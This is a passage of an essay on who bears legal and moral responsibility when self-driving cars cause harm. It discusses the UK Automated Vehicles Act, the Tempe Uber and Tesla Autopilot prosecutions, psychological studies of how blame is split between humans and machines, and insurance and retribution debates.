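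The second car could qualify. While it drove itself on the motorway, the shopper would be its "user-in-charge" and would have immunity from prosecution for the way it drove, including for speeding. She would still have to be fit to drive and make sure the car was insured and roadworthy. After a takeover request, which the Act calls a transition demand, the immunity lasts for a set period. If she hasn't taken over by then, she becomes liable for the driving again, although the car must still be able to cope safely with a user who doesn't respond.

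Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer. This company is responsible for ensuring that the car continues to meet the authorisation standard. Regulators can fine it, order it to correct problems, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Giving false safety information or withholding it is a crime, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. A taxi without a user-in-charge also needs a licensed operator.

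The Act answers part of de Jong's objection in practice, because it names the responsible company in advance, and that company can't escape its duties by blaming a supplier. But the Act doesn't put a new defendant in the user's place. If an authorised car drives dangerously and kills somebody, even though its maker was careful and honest with the regulators, there may be no one to convict of a driving offence. Regulators can still act against the company, but a bereaved family may not see a fine or a suspended authorisation as a substitute for a trial.

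The government is bringing the Act into force in stages. In June 2025 it said it aimed to implement the full scheme in the second half of 2027 and would allow pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026. On that timetable, no British driver has the immunity yet.

### Prosecuting the supervisor

In 2019, an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber in the Tempe crash. The following year, a grand jury charged Rafaela Vasquez, the Uber employee supervising the car, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to a lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

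Private owners can face charges too. In 2019 Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla, with Autopilot on, ran a red light in Gardena, California, and killed two people in another car. He pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter and received probation in 2023.

Vasquez was paid to watch the road and had time to act, so it is reasonable to hold her partly responsible. It is doubtful that she should have been the only one charged, since federal investigators had also criticised Uber. Criminal courts need proof of a defendant's fault beyond reasonable doubt, which is easier to draw from a recording of a driver looking at her phone than from company decisions that may be spread over many meetings and managers.

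The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator with limited control can absorb blame and protect the company and its technology. The term only partly fits Vasquez, because she had more control than she used. It would fit the shopper better if she were prosecuted for a failure that gave her no time to brake.

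### Whom people blame

Prosecutors and jurors bring ordinary moral judgements to these cases, and psychologists have begun to measure those judgements. Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, presented 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany with Sparrow's example of an aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers. The study concerned a weapon and a deliberate war crime, so it provides only indirect evidence about car crashes.

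Some participants read that a human pilot had dropped the bomb, and others that an AI system flying the aircraft had. They then rated the moral responsibility of the pilot and of the general who had sent the aircraft, from 1 to 7. Both groups considered the bombing equally wrong. Participants held the AI pilot less responsible than the human pilot, but its average rating was still above the middle of the scale. They held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI, though less responsible than the human pilot who dropped the bomb. The average rating for the general and pilot together was about the same in both versions.

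De Jong worried that blame spread over many people might not add up to enough. In this study the total blame did not shrink, but people assigned part of it to a machine, which can't be held accountable. Kneer and Christen warn that people with dubious motives could escape blame by exploiting this tendency. They also see support for Danaher's retribution gap, but the support is partial because they asked who was responsible, not whether anyone should be punished.

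In a study published in 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to allocate blame in imagined cases where a car killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control of it. One was the main driver, and the other could step in. When only one made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less than the human.

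A fatal crash in a supervised car often happens because the software fails to brake and the driver fails to catch the error. Awad and colleagues concluded that the public may react too weakly to faulty driving software and that leaving juries to set the safety standard case by case could be a mistake. They suggested that national regulation might be necessary. The Key Largo verdict is consistent with their concern, since the jury put most of the fault on the driver, McGee. But he was speeding with his eyes off the road, so an unbiased jury might have done the same.

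Later experiments found the opposite bias. Peng Liu and Yong Du asked 1,045 people about imagined crashes that either the human or the automation had caused in a car they both controlled. People judged the crash more harshly when the automation had caused it, gave more blame to the automation and its creators, and thought the victim should receive more compensation. People may judge software harshly when it fails by itself and more leniently when a careless driver is also to blame. If so, a carmaker would benefit from keeping a human in the driver's seat, even one who can't do much.

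### Paying for harm and answering for it

Compensation is the easier problem because someone can pay without having done anything wrong. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay when a car the government recognises as self-driving causes an accident while driving itself. An injured cyclist doesn't have to prove that anyone was at fault, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was. The insurer may refuse to cover the policyholder's own injuries if they result from a failure to install an update that she knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. If the cyclist is hit by a car that its driver must supervise, he claims against the driver's ordinary insurance instead, and usually has to show that the driver was careless.

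Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's shared tax or compulsory insurance would work similarly. None of these schemes determines who deserves blame. An insurance payment can cover a widower's lost income without anyone admitting a mistake, and a driver who was badly at fault may pay only a higher premium.

Juries award punitive damages to punish a company, but the money goes to the victims. In *Benavides*, they were nearly five times what Tesla owed in compensation. An insurance scheme that replaced such lawsuits would pay victims faster, but it would remove one of the few ways ordinary people can publicly condemn a company's conduct.

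After the Tempe crash, Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of her death, while the criminal case against Vasquez took more than five years to reach a guilty plea. Meanwhile, people near Phoenix slashed the tyres of self-driving vans that another company was testing and threw rocks at them. Steven Kraaijeveld describes these attacks as apparent retaliation in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*.

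Kraaijeveld thinks that retributive anger is poor evidence that anyone deserves punishment. He draws on an evolutionary argument that humans developed this anger because punishment had useful effects, such as deterring harm. If that explains the feeling, people would have it whether or not punishment was right for its own sake. He concludes that when a machine causes harm and no one is clearly to blame, we should try to control the wish to punish, as we would an unconscious prejudice.

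His advice suits a crash in which the driver and the company both took proper care. It is less useful to Herzberg's family or Angulo, who had particular people to be angry with and faced the harder question of how much blame the companies deserved.
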